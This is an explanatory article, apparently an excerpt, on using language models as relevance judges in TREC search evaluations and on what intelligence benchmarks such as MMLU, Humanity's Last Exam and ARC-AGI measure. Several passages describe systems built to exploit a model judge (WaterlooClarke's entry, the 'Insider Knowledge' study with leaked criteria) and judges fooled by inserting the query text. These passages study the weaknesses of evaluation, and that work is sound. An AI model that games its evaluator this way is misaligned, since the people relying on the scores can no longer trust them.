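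Thomas and colleagues then tested a version of GPT-4 on 3,000 labelled documents from an older TREC collection, using 32 prompts. Kappa ranged from 0.20 to 0.64, depending on the prompt. It rose by 0.21 on average when the prompt asked the model to rate how well the page matched the searcher's intent and how trustworthy it was before giving an overall grade. Telling the model that it was a "search quality rater" lowered kappa slightly. Even rewordings of the best prompt produced kappas from 0.50 to 0.72, and the researchers couldn't tell by reading the prompts which would do well.

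With the best of the 32 prompts, tau for the ranking of 110 systems was between 0.77 and 0.86, depending on the scoring formula. The labels were much less reliable for finding the queries on which a system did badly. Tau for the ranking of the 250 queries by difficulty was 0.42 to 0.44.

At Bing, the researchers checked labels against about 2.5 million pairs of results in which the person who made the search had rated one above the other. GPT-4 was 28% more accurate than typical crowd workers at predicting these preferences, at a twentieth of the cost. Microsoft employees were 24% more accurate than the crowd workers. Agreement with searchers is better evidence of usefulness than agreement with outside labellers, but the prompt and the version of GPT-4 are private, so others can't repeat the test.

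### UMBRELA

Upadhyay, Pradeep and colleagues (2024), in *UMBRELA*, reproduced Bing's method as an open-source tool that uses the public version of GPT-4o. The name is a recursive acronym for "UMbrela is the Bing RELevance Assessor". The tool's prompt contains a query, a passage and this scale:

| Grade | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 0 | The passage has nothing to do with the query. |
| 1 | It seems related but doesn't answer the query. |
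| 2 | It has some answer, but this may be unclear or buried in other material. |
| 3 | It is dedicated to the query and contains the exact answer. |

The prompt then has the model consider the intent behind the search, rate how well the passage matches a likely intent, rate how trustworthy the passage is, and weigh these to reach a final grade. The model should print only the final grade.

The passage that repeats the programmer's query should get a 1, so the scale distinguishes passages that answer the query from those that are only on the topic. It doesn't show whether an answer would be useful to a particular person, because the model has to infer what the searcher wanted from the query alone. The difference between 2 and 3 depends partly on what else is in the passage, so a correct answer buried in a long discussion gets a 2.

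Upadhyay and colleagues tested the tool on TREC data from 2019 to 2023. Kappa on the four grades was between 0.31 and 0.37, but tau for system rankings was between 0.87 and 0.94. GPT-4o matched the human grade on about 75% of the passages that people graded 0, but on only about 30% of those they graded 2. Some disagreements were human mistakes. For example, one assessor gave the top grade to a description of Thailand's flag for a query about the daily life of Thai people, while GPT-4o gave it a 0.

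Farzi and Dietz (2025), in *Does UMBRELA Work on Other LLMs?*, ran the same prompt on other models. The table shows their results for 35 systems from the 2023 evaluation, along with the original GPT-4o figures.

| Model | Kappa (four grades) | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.31 | 0.91 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.26 | 0.93 |
| LLaMA-3.3-70B | 0.23 | 0.95 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 0.19 | 0.93 |
| FLAN-T5-large | 0.06 | 0.87 |

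FLAN-T5-large, a small model, ranked the systems almost as well as GPT-4o, even though its grades agreed with people's only slightly more than chance would predict. It did worse on the 2020 data, where tau was 0.72.

These tests used old labels, which the models might have seen in training, so the organisers of TREC's 2024 evaluation of RAG systems collected new queries from Bing's logs shortly before the deadline. *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models* (Upadhyay, Campos and colleagues, 2024) compared UMBRELA's labels with those of NIST's assessors on 27 queries. For 77 entries from 19 teams, tau was 0.89 when the top 20 passages were scored and 0.94 when the top 100 were.

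The assessors were stricter than UMBRELA. Both gave the top grade to 263 passages, but UMBRELA also gave it to 384 that the assessors graded one step lower. In related tests with other queries, some of the disagreements were about how much a reader may infer. For a query about what Marius changed in the Roman empire, UMBRELA gave the top grade to a passage of clues that describe Marius without naming him, while the assessor marked it irrelevant. The study had no second group of assessors, so it can't show whether UMBRELA's grades differed from the assessors' grades more than another group's would have.

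A model and a person may agree that a document is relevant but base that judgment on different parts of it. In *LLMs as Assessors*, Saha, Mitra and Dutta (2026) had models mark the relevant text in Wikipedia articles and compared it with what people had already highlighted. In one test, people had highlighted an average of 62% of the text that GPT-4.1-mini marked, and the model found 72% of what they had highlighted. The models had particular trouble with long articles in which only a short passage was relevant.

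### The 2025 track

For the 2025 evaluation, TREC replaced short queries with requests of two or three sentences, which it calls narratives. The request about sport and society is one of 105. Two OpenAI models broke each request into at most ten sub-questions, which people then reviewed and edited where necessary. The request about sport has nine, including athletes' pay, inclusion and advances in equipment. The relevance grade depends on how many of them a passage covers:

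| Grade | Sub-questions covered |
|---|---|
| 0 | None, and the passage is unrelated to the request |
| 1 | None, but the passage is related |
| 2 | One |
| 3 | Two or three |
| 4 | Four or more |

This scale gives higher scores to passages that cover more topics. A passage with an excellent account of athletes' pay and nothing else gets a 2. The passage on scholarships, integration and business gets a 4, even though part of it only announces what its author will examine.

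NIST's assessors labelled passages for 22 of the requests. An ensemble of GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Qwen3 Thinking 32B and two sizes of GPT-OSS also labelled them. The models' prompt included a rule to lower the grade by one if a passage contained some irrelevant material, and by two if it contained a lot. The description of the human scale doesn't include this rule, and the difference may account for some of the disagreement between the models and the assessors.

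The 46 search systems rank in nearly the same order under both sets of labels. Upadhyay and colleagues list the nDCG of each system's top 30 passages under each set. Only 41 of the 1,035 pairs of systems change order, which makes Kendall's tau 0.92. The same two systems come first and second. Under the human labels, the systems in each of those 41 pairs score within 0.03 of each other, while the scores of all 46 range from 0.26 to 0.69.

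In a separate task, teams submitted relevance labels instead of search results, and the organisers compared these with the assessors' labels. The best entries gave the same grade as the assessors on only 30% to 34% of passages. One of these entries agreed 32% of the time but had a kappa of 0.00, so it did no better than chance. The entry with 34% agreement had a kappa of 0.21, the highest in the task. An ensemble that the organisers entered agreed only 27% of the time but had a kappa of 0.18.

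### Why rankings agree when labels don't

This is partly because these measures of agreement count only identical grades, while a ranking depends on which passages have higher grades than others. Suppose a model grades every passage one point higher than people do, and two systems return the same three passages in opposite orders. None of the model's grades would match people's, but they would still rank the two systems the same way.

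| | Human grades | Model's grades | nDCG (human) | nDCG (model) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First system | 2, 1, 0 | 3, 2, 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Second system | 0, 1, 2 | 1, 2, 3 | 0.62 | 0.79 |

The model and the people disagree on every label, but the first system scores higher with either set of labels. The second system's score is too high, however, which narrows the gap between the two. Judges differ a great deal in leniency. In *DM-Lab at TREC 2026 RAG*, Ministral gave a grade of at least 2 to 75.9% of the pooled documents, and GPT-5.5 to 49.4%. nDCG scores from different judges therefore aren't comparable, even if the judges rank the systems correctly.

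Random mistakes also tend to cancel out over many queries. Suppose one system is truly 0.05 better than another on every query, and a model's wrong labels typically shift the measured gap by 0.15 in either direction. If the shifts follow a bell curve, the worse system will score higher on 37% of queries. When the gap is averaged over 27 independent queries, the typical shift falls to 0.15/√27, or about 0.03, and the worse system will score higher only 4% of the time.

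In the 2024 results, UMBRELA's ranking of the 77 entries was closer to the assessors' ranking when both used more queries. When Upadhyay and colleagues ranked the entries on one query at a time, tau averaged 0.55, which means the two rankings agreed on the order of about 78% of pairs. Tau averaged 0.77 with random sets of nine queries and was 0.89 with all 27.

Wrong labels also do less harm to comparisons between systems because systems often differ widely in quality and return many of the same passages. If two systems both rank a passage first, a wrong label on it changes both scores in the same direction. Mistakes don't cancel out when they favour one kind of system, as can happen when the judge is the same model that a system used to choose its results.

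How accurate the labels must be therefore depends on their use. Farzi and Dietz conclude from their tests of UMBRELA that a small model may be good enough to rank search systems, but they recommend larger models such as GPT-4o for labeling training data, where each label matters. A developer who wants to know which queries a search engine handles badly also needs more accurate labels, because there are far fewer labels for each query than for the whole system.

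## Whether model relevance ratings can replace human ones

If rough labels are good enough to rank search systems, evaluators may not need people to label documents at all. Upadhyay and colleagues concluded from TREC's 2024 evaluation that UMBRELA's labels "can replace fully manual judgments" for measuring how well whole systems perform. One of the eight researchers, Ian Soboroff of NIST, had argued the opposite earlier that year in *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments* (2024).

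### The case for replacement

One argument for replacing human ratings is that model ratings rank systems in much the same order. Kendall's tau between UMBRELA's ranking and the NIST assessors' was 0.89 in 2024, and an ensemble of models reached 0.92 in 2025. *Benchmarking LLM-based Relevance Judgment Methods* (2025) suggests 0.9 as the minimum for replacing human labels. The match also doesn't depend on one model or prompt. *Judging the Judges: A Collection of LLM-Generated Relevance Judgements* (Rahmani, Siro and colleagues, 2025) compared 42 sets of model labels and found that many ranked systems consistently, though some models graded more generously than others.

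Human labels are also expensive. Soboroff reports that a typical TREC track needs about six contractors for two to four weeks, and NIST has to train and monitor them. In 2024 its assessors judged only 27 of the 301 queries by the standard method, while UMBRELA covered all 301. A system's score depends partly on which queries are in the test, and with 11 times as many queries this source of error shrinks by a factor of about 3.3, the square root of 11. A larger set of individually worse labels could therefore rank systems more reliably.

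People are inconsistent too. According to *LLMs can be Fooled into Labelling a Document as Relevant* (2025), an assessor may consider a document very relevant until they see a better one, then grade similar documents more strictly. A model that labels each document separately doesn't change its standard in this way. People also misread queries. For "why are cancer rates higher on the east coast", a NIST assessor gave the top grade to a passage about people of Eastern European Jewish heritage. UMBRELA marked it irrelevant, and Upadhyay and colleagues agreed.

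Finally, a benchmark only has to rank systems correctly, and researchers accepted long ago that imperfect labels can do this. Soboroff cites a 1998 study by Ellen Voorhees, which found that people disagree about relevance without changing the order of the systems. If evaluators tolerate disagreement between two people because the ranking stays the same, they have little reason to reject a model for disagreeing with people to the same extent.

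### Agreement at the top of the ranking

In *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*, Clarke and Dietz (2024) reanalysed the 2024 results. They confirmed the overall match but pointed out that weak systems inflate it, because any reasonable set of labels can separate them from strong ones. Researchers usually need to know whether a new system beats the best existing ones, which is a much harder comparison.

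Tau is 1 minus twice the share of pairs that two rankings put in opposite orders, so it is 0.52 when 24% of pairs are swapped. Clarke and Dietz give 0.51 for the top 20 systems because they rounded the 24%. Their groups are the systems that scored best under the human labels.

| Systems compared | Kendall's tau | Pairs in opposite orders |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.89 | 6% |
| Top 60 | 0.85 | 8% |
| Top 20 | 0.51 | 24% |
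| Top 15 | 0.56 | 21% |

Pairs of systems within the top 20 make up about 7% of all pairs but account for roughly 30% of the disagreements. The system ranked first under UMBRELA's labels came fifth under the human labels, and the system ranked first under the human labels came sixth under UMBRELA's.

Clarke and Dietz acknowledge that some of this could be noise, since people had labelled only 27 queries and nobody had calculated error bars. Two groups of people might also disagree about the order of 20 similar systems, so a tau of 0.51 doesn't show that UMBRELA is worse than another person. In the 2025 results, only systems with nearly equal scores changed order, which is what noise would produce. Still, Clarke and Dietz are right that such evidence can't justify using UMBRELA to decide which of two leading systems is better.

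Noise is a less likely explanation for one system that came fifth under UMBRELA's labels and 28th under people's.

### Circularity

Clarke's team, WaterlooClarke, had designed that system to exploit a model judge. It took the top 20 documents from each of 15 preliminary searches and had GPT-4o grade them, then compare the best ones in pairs to settle their order. UMBRELA also uses GPT-4o, but with a different prompt, so keeping UMBRELA's prompt secret wouldn't have prevented the exploit.

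A search evaluation is circular when the model that labels the results is the same as, or similar to, the one that chose them. If the model overrates a passage, the system ranks it too high and the judge counts it as a success, even though people who read it see a mistake.

Developers can cause this without meaning to cheat, because ordering results by a model's ratings is a good idea. WaterlooClarke's second entry took the organisers' baseline system and re-sorted its results by model ratings. The re-sorting moved the system from ninth to fourth place under the human labels, and from seventh to third under UMBRELA's. Other developers will probably do the same.

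To see what would happen if everyone did, Clarke and Dietz re-sorted every 2024 system's results by UMBRELA's grades, then scored the new lists with both human and UMBRELA labels. Scores from the human labels improved throughout. Among the top 60 systems, tau between the two resulting rankings fell to 0.63, with 18% of pairs in opposite orders. Among the top 20, it was 0.44, not far below the original 0.51.

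Among the top five systems, tau was −0.40, which means that the two sets of labels put seven of the ten pairs in opposite orders. This gives no reason to trust UMBRELA's labels to identify the best system. It also doesn't prove that they rank the top systems backwards, since two random orders of five systems would disagree on at least seven pairs about a quarter of the time.

The scores are stronger evidence. Twelve systems scored above 0.95 with UMBRELA's labels, which suggests they had almost no room left to improve. With human labels, the same systems scored between 0.68 and 0.72. Part of that gap may be ordinary disagreement between people. Results ordered by one person's labels wouldn't score 1.00 under another person's labels either, and nobody has measured how far short they would fall.

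The simulation is also a worst case, because it used the same labels for sorting and scoring. A system that relied on another model would match the judge less closely. If a judge graded exactly as people do, re-sorting by its grades would raise both scores equally. The harm from circularity is proportional to the judge's mistakes, so better models should reduce it.

### Soboroff's ceiling

Soboroff argues that the problem lies in the task itself, because judging whether a document is relevant and ranking documents by how relevant they seem both involve predicting relevance. If a model were the best available judge, a search engine could use it to rank results, and cost would be the only obstacle.

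He derives from this a limit on what any evaluation can measure. Sorting documents by their labels gives a perfect score, whoever made the labels. If a new system finds a relevant document that the judge wrongly rejected, the system loses points. Labels from a 2024 model would therefore penalise a later model wherever it improved on the old one.

Human labels also impose a ceiling, because they can't show that a system is better than people. Soboroff accepts this limit because search systems exist to serve people, which he thinks makes human judgment the ideal.

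The proof limits the highest possible score, but it doesn't determine how systems rank below that limit. If the judge's mistakes are unrelated to the systems' mistakes, a better system will still outscore a worse one on average. But a worse system can overtake a better one if it repeats the judge's mistakes. Soboroff's argument is therefore strongest when the judge and the systems share a model, which he regards as certain to happen.

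An experiment he published with two colleagues in 2001 shows how labels can produce wrong rankings for the best systems in particular. They picked documents at random from the pool and labelled them relevant. Under these labels, the best systems looked like the worst. Other researchers later explained that systems had scored well for finding the same documents as other systems. The best and worst systems both retrieve unusual documents, and random labels don't show whether those documents are relevant.

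*Re-Rankers as Relevance Judges* (Meng, Mo and colleagues, 2026) tested whether rating and ranking are interchangeable by using eight rerankers, models that reorder the results of a first search, as judges. In about 40–50% of cases, the rerankers agreed with human labels and human system rankings better than UMBRELA did. But each tended to give its own results the highest score, followed by those of rerankers from the same family. For example, the 7-billion- and 13-billion-parameter versions of RankLLaMA each put itself first and the other second.

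The same experiment exposed a weakness of human labels. Rank1, a newer family of rerankers, did well as a judge but scored poorly as a reranker under the human labels. People had labelled only 71–88% of the documents in its top ten results, compared with about 95% or more for the other rerankers. Unlabelled documents count as irrelevant, so Rank1 may have lost points for good documents that nobody had labelled. A model could label the missing documents cheaply, but the judges from the two older families also rated Rank1 poorly, sometimes little better than a keyword search.

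### Judges that favour model-based rankers

Balog, Metzler and Qin (2025), in *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants*, looked for bias using rankings whose quality they controlled. For each query, they took 100 passages from a keyword search and sorted them by human grade, which gives the best possible order under the human labels. They made worse versions by swapping passages between the top and bottom, then compared these rankings with those of real, model-based systems. The table shows nDCG for the top ten passages on TREC's 2019 queries.

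| Ranking | Human labels | Gemini 1.5 Pro's labels |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword search | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| RankT5, a trained reranker | 0.73 | 0.92 |
| Reranking by Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| Sorted by human grade, first and last passages swapped | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Sorted by human grade | 0.89 | 0.86 |

The sorted list scored well above both rerankers with human labels, but below both with Gemini 1.5 Pro's labels. A judge's preference for its own model family can't fully explain this reversal, because RankT5 isn't in the Gemini family.

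Balog and colleagues interpret the reversal as a bias towards model-based rankers. But the list sorted by human grade has the same advantage under human labels that UMBRELA's re-sorted lists have under UMBRELA's, because each is scored against the labels used to sort it and gets credit even where those labels are wrong. The models may share errors that people don't make, or they may agree on passages that the assessors misjudged. The experiment can't separate these explanations, but it does show that the choice of labeller can determine which kind of system scores higher.

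Gemini 1.5 Pro's labels also showed no significant difference between RankT5 and another reranker, although the human labels did, and showed a significant difference between two systems where the human labels showed none. On the 2019 queries, both sets of labels put each of these pairs in the same order and differed only in whether the difference was significant.

The bias seems to come from which passages models rate as relevant, rather than from a preference for machine-written prose. When Gemini 1.5 Flash rewrote the documents in 4,000 query–document pairs, Gemini 1.5 Pro's grades didn't rise, though this test covers only one pair of models.

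### Overrating

In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested four small open models (3 to 8 billion parameters) on the TREC collections from 2019 and 2020. On a scale from 0 to 3, the models overrated 45–67% of passages, meaning they graded them higher than people had, and underrated only 5–12%. They rarely gave an irrelevant passage a 3, but often gave it a 1 or a 2.

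If a judge raised every grade by the same amount, the systems would usually stay in the same order. Raising only some grades does more harm. For example, the list of three passages that people graded 3, 0 and 2 has an nDCG of 0.94. If the judge raises the 0 to a 2, the grades become 3, 2 and 2, which is already the best order, so nDCG rises to 1. A second system that returned the same passages with the human grades in the order 3, 2, 0 would also score 1, so the judge would rate the two systems equally even though the second ranked the passages better.

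Overrating can also favour systems that match the query's words over systems that find answers. Yu and colleagues inserted the query itself, such as "do goldfish grow", at the start of irrelevant passages. Gemma-3-4B then gave most of them the top grade, though Mistral-7B and Qwen-3-8B were fairly resistant. When they instead inserted a sentence that answered the query without using its words, most of the models gave only a 1 or a 2. With a judge like Gemma, adding more queries wouldn't remove this error.

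The study can't show how much larger models overrate. It also used variants of a single prompt, short passages, and public labels that the models may have seen in training. Larger models can be lenient too. In the 2024 evaluation, UMBRELA, which runs on GPT-4o, gave a grade of 0 to about a third of the pooled passages, while the assessors gave it to about half. But with one of the prompts that Thomas and colleagues tested, GPT-4 was stricter than the assessors, marking 44% of documents as not relevant compared with their 33%. Leniency varies with the model, the prompt and the collection, so evaluators have to measure it for the judge they use.

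The score used to compare systems also matters. *Jev-as-a-Judge for Brazilian Portuguese Information Retrieval* (2026) describes studies in which systems ranked similarly under model and human labels when scored by nDCG, but not when scored by precision, the share of the top ten results that are relevant.

### Dividing the work between people and models

A common compromise is for a model to grade the passages first and a person to correct it. Upadhyay and colleagues tried two versions in 2024. In one, assessors saw only the passages that UMBRELA had graded above 0, but not the grades themselves. In the other, they also saw the grades and could change them. Both versions cut the number of passages to read by about 40%, but neither produced a ranking clearly closer to the fully human one than UMBRELA did alone. The researchers concluded that the extra human work had no obvious benefit.

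The assessors labelled different queries under each method, which weakens that conclusion. On single queries, tau between UMBRELA's ranking and the assessors' averaged 0.55 when people worked alone, 0.62 when UMBRELA filtered the passages, and 0.72 when people saw its grades. The difference in queries may explain some of the rise, but people may also have deferred to the grades they saw. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (Dietz, Zendel and colleagues, 2025) suggests adding deliberately wrong labels to check whether assessors notice them.

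Having people write the criteria, as Dietz does, stops the judge from rating a passage highly merely because it resembles what a model would choose. It also lets anyone check a verdict against the criterion and the quoted text. In the 2025 TREC evaluation, models drafted the sub-questions, so the results could depend more on what models tend to rate as relevant.

Human criteria give less protection if a system can guess them. *Insider Knowledge* (Dietz, Li and colleagues, 2026) altered a question-answering system to produce what a model judge would look for. The system achieved near-perfect scores when parts of the evaluation, such as the judge's prompt or the human-written list of facts, leaked or were predictable. For example, if a question is about merging date ranges, a model could easily guess that the list mentions sorting. Criteria are safer when they reflect something only the person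 asking would know, such as which library their company already uses.

Another option is to reserve one model for judging and ban it from the systems under test. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* also proposes using several judges and dropping the vote of any judge related to the system being graded. Such separation prevents a system from copying the judge exactly, but Balog and colleagues' results suggest that models from different families can still favour the same passages. Separation is easier when the system contains no language model, as with the design company Canva's search engine. Canva had a model invent documents and matching queries to test the engine, then tested promising changes on real users.

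People can also label part of the collection and leave the rest to a model. Saha and colleagues describe the aim of giving people only the documents the model is unsure about. This would probably fail for small models, because Yu and colleagues found them almost equally confident whether right or wrong. On the 2019 data, Qwen-3-8B's average confidence was 0.977 when it correctly accepted a passage and 0.976 when it wrongly accepted one. *LLM-Assisted Relevance Assessments* (2024) proposes correcting the model's probabilities with human labels first, but this correction works better if the model is less confident when it is wrong.

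*Hybrid Pooling with LLMs via Relevance Context Learning* (2026) tests a simpler rule, in which people label the top three documents from each system and a model labels the rest. The first three positions carry 47% of the weight in an nDCG score over ten documents, so people label the documents where mistakes would affect the score most. The human labels can also serve as examples for the model. This fits an exception that Soboroff allows, since a judge that has seen human labels for the test queries has information that the systems lack. *Topic-Specific Classifiers are Better Relevance Judges than Prompted LLMs* (2025) similarly uses 256 initial human judgments to train small classifiers for individual queries.

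Balog and colleagues warn against using a model only to fill gaps in human labels. If the model is more lenient than the assessors, the systems with the most unlabelled documents gain an unfair advantage. The researchers recommend using the same judge and settings for every system, and checking the judge against human labels on a representative sample. That sample has to include results from the new systems, because a judge that was accurate on older systems may make the same mistakes as the new ones.

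To choose the best system, a model can shortlist candidates and people can label their results. In 2024, UMBRELA ranked the assessors' favourite sixth, so the shortlist would have had to be longer than five to include it. With a shortlist of ten, labelling each system's top 20 passages on 27 queries takes at most 5,400 labels, compared with about 9,000 for the full pool. The assessors would also have caught the entry that WaterlooClarke built to fool the judge.

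## Intelligence benchmarks and what they measure

People treat a model's score on an intelligence benchmark as a measure of its general ability. General ability can mean how much the model knows, how efficiently it learns something unfamiliar, or how its abilities compare with a person's, and a model can be strong in one of these senses and weak in another. By July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding open problem in mathematics. Yet OpenAI wrote in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that it was "puzzled" by the model's low scores on a set of simple puzzle games.

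### Breadth of knowledge

*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced MMLU, which measures general ability as the percentage of correct answers to nearly 16,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from law to virology. In one physics question, a dropped ball accelerates at 9.8 m/s², and the model has to choose the acceleration of a ball just after someone throws it downward. The options are 9.8, more, less, and "cannot say" without the speed of the throw. The answer is 9.8, because only gravity acts on the ball once it has left the hand. Guessing would give a score of 25%. GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020, and leading models had passed 90% by the end of 2024.

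Phan, Gatti and colleagues wrote *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) because MMLU had become too easy. Nearly 1,000 experts contributed to its 2,500 questions. One question is how many paired tendons a small bone in a hummingbird's tail supports. About a quarter of the questions are multiple-choice, and the rest need a short answer, which a model judge compares with the stored one. The score is again the percentage correct. The organisers accepted only questions that leading models of the time got wrong, which is partly why the best score in the original paper was 8%.

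By November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 74.2% with tools, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. The models that scored 8% or less had no tools, so some of the rise comes from searching the web and running code. When a model can use a search engine, the exam also measures how well it finds information. But most of the improvement remains without tools. An earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, scored 56.8% without tools and 64.7% with them, according to *Humanity’s Last Exam*, a web page summarising Anthropic's tests. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a score of 59.1% for Claude Fable 5.1 on its own text-only version of the exam.

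Even a score without tools may not come from a single model. When Anthropic's safety filters flag a request, Anthropic sometimes sends it to an older model. When Artificial Analysis (2026) tested Claude Fable 5, this happened in about 8% of tasks across all the benchmarks it ran, mostly on scientific questions such as those in Humanity's Last Exam.

### Efficiency at learning

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet argued that skill at a task is a poor measure of intelligence, because a developer can produce it with enough built-in knowledge or practice. A chess program can beat every human player without being able to learn draughts. Chollet defines a system's intelligence as its "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", taking into account its "priors, experience, and generalization difficulty". In simplified form, the formula is

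$$\text{intelligence} = \text{average over tasks of } \frac{GD}{P+E}$$

Here $P$ stands for priors, the relevant knowledge a system starts with, and $E$ for its experience of the task. $GD$ is generalisation difficulty, or how far the task goes beyond what the system has prepared for. Suppose two systems each start with one unit of relevant knowledge and reach the same skill at a new game, the first after one unit of practice and the second after four. The first scores $GD/2$ and the second $GD/5$, so the first is 2.5 times as intelligent on this task.

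Nobody can measure these quantities directly in a language model, so Chollet's ARC-AGI benchmarks use new puzzles that require only basic knowledge, such as counting and recognising objects. In ARC-AGI-2, each puzzle has a few pairs of coloured grids, and the model has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. In a simple puzzle, each first grid might contain several grey shapes, and the second might show the same shapes with the largest one in red. The model then applies the rule to a new grid and has to get every cell right in one of two attempts.

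According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a report on the yearly competition that uses the ARC-AGI puzzles, two to ten members of the public tried each ARC-AGI-2 task, and at least two solved it. This doesn't show that a typical person could solve every task.

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the grid puzzles with turn-based games and doesn't tell the player the rules or the goal. One game is a maze with guards and moving patrols. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the benchmark measures whether a model finishes and how many actions it needs. The organisation tested about 500 people and set the human baseline for each level at the median number of actions among those who completed it. Under the scoring rule at launch, a model that needed more actions than the baseline scored the square of the ratio of the baseline to its own action count. For example, a model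 that used 40 actions on a level with a baseline of 20 scored (20/40)², or 25%, for that level.

Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from near zero within a year. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that in spring 2026, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%. The table shows scores for three recent models, taken from ARC Prize's leaderboard and from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), a news report on the competition's results.

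| Model | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3, provider adapter | ARC-AGI-3, standard harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 95.8% | 100% | 70.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.8% | 97.7% | 81.2% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 91.3% | 97.5% | 49.8% |

The last two columns differ in the harness, the software that connects the model to the game. With the standard harness, a model can carry forward only the notes it writes. The provider adapter also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations. GPT-6.2 Astra leads with the adapter and Claude Fable 5.2 leads with the standard harness, so which model learns more efficiently depends on how the test handles memory. The standard harness gives a fairer comparison between companies, while the adapter is closer to how customers use the models.

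Specially built systems can also do well with much less computing power. The winner of the ARC-AGI-2 competition scored 91.25% this year, compared with 24% for last year's winner. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard using four modest graphics cards and no internet access. The entry combined a compressed open model with several agents that wrote and tested programs for each puzzle. Frieder credits the score to many such choices together. This score measures the whole system, so the language model alone might do far worse.

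The human comparison covers only part of Chollet's definition. With the adapter, GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, beat the human baseline on 96% of levels and used about half as many actions on average. This is impressive, especially because the baseline leaves out people who failed to complete a level. But the number of actions measures only $E$, the experience of the game. It doesn't measure $P$, prior knowledge, which is very different for a person and a model trained on a large part of the internet. ARC Prize doesn't consider the model artificial general intelligence (AGI), partly because the games have fixed rules and goals, unlike most of the real world.

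### A profile of abilities

In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Hendrycks, Song and colleagues define AGI as an AI that can match or exceed the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". They measure this using the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists developed by studying how people's scores on different mental tests correlate. They test ten abilities: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, reasoning about new problems, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, vision, hearing, and speed. Each ability is worth 10% of the total score.

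GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 57%. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics but zero for storing long-term memories. Hendrycks and colleagues chose to weight the abilities equally, and they warn that the total can mislead. A model could score 90% and still be a poor replacement for an employee because it couldn't remember anything from one day to the next.

*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) tests ten models on tasks that include a version of the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which psychologists use to measure how well people adapt to changing rules. The model has to match a card to one of four others by colour, shape or number. It isn't told which rule applies, only whether each choice was right. After five correct matches in a row, the rule changes without warning. The score for each rule is 5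 divided by the number of guesses the model needed, so a model that takes eight guesses gets 0.625. Any rule it doesn't complete scores zero.

Separate scores can show where a model differs from people. In another of the researchers' tests, players search boxes for hidden tokens without returning to boxes they have already ruled out. Eleven people averaged 0.90 from memory and 0.98 when they could see their earlier moves. The models always had their earlier moves, but some still scored close to zero on the harder picture version. GPT-5's score rose from 0.63 to 0.99 when the researchers added a text description that contained no new information, so its difficulty was mainly with reading the picture. These models are older than those in the ARC table, so newer ones may no longer have this weakness.

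### Fixed answers and wrong answer keys

MMLU, Humanity's Last Exam and ARC-AGI-2 compare outputs with an answer key. This makes grading fast and repeatable, and a model can't gain marks by writing longer answers or using more bullet points. When a model judge grades Humanity's Last Exam, it only has to decide whether two short answers mean the same thing, which is much easier than rating an essay.

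The drawback is that the benchmark can include only problems with short, agreed answers, and the answer format can change the results. Haznitrama and colleagues gave models the same 200 pattern puzzles, first with eight answer options and then with none. With options, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 56% and GPT-5 scored 54%. Without them, Claude fell to 38.5% and GPT-5 rose to 60.5%.

A benchmark's answer key can also be wrong. In *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), Gema, Leang and colleagues estimated that 6.5% of MMLU's questions contain an error, such as a wrong answer marked correct or two correct options. They found errors in 57% of the virology questions they checked. A model that knew every subject perfectly would lose marks on many of these questions, so the difference between 91% and 93% on MMLU means very little.

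The answers to harder questions are harder to check. FutureHouse, a non-profit research laboratory, reported in 2025 that published research contradicted the answers to about 29% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. For a question about the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, the official answer was oganesson, but scientists have made only a few atoms of this element, and it may not be a gas. The exam's organisers later found that experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers in a sample from biology, chemistry and health. HLE-Diamond, a newer version of the exam, has 1,000 questions that its makers cleaned up with help from researchers.

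*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra et al., 2026) tested GPT-6 Astra on 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics. Several answers first marked wrong turned out to be right, because the model had found errors in the human solutions. Its final score was 49 out of 50.

Like unfair unit tests, errors in the answer key matter more as models improve. Suppose the key is wrong on 50 of 1,000 questions, and that models are as accurate on those 50 as on the rest but never give the key's wrong answer. A model that is right half the time has 525 answers marked wrong, of which 25 (under 5%) are correct. A model that is right 98% of the time has 69 answers marked wrong, of which 49 (71%) are correct. To find out how good the stronger model is, an evaluator has to recheck the answers marked wrong.

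Answer keys have the same limit that Soboroff described for relevance labels, since scoring a model against a key can't show that the model knows more than the person who wrote the key. But physicists can correct a key by rechecking the calculation, and there is no equivalent check for which of two essays is clearer.

### From many scores to one number

Developers usually report scores on many benchmarks, and a buyer may want a single number to compare. The simplest method is a weighted average. If a model scores $s_i$ on benchmark $i$, which has weight $w_i$, its index is

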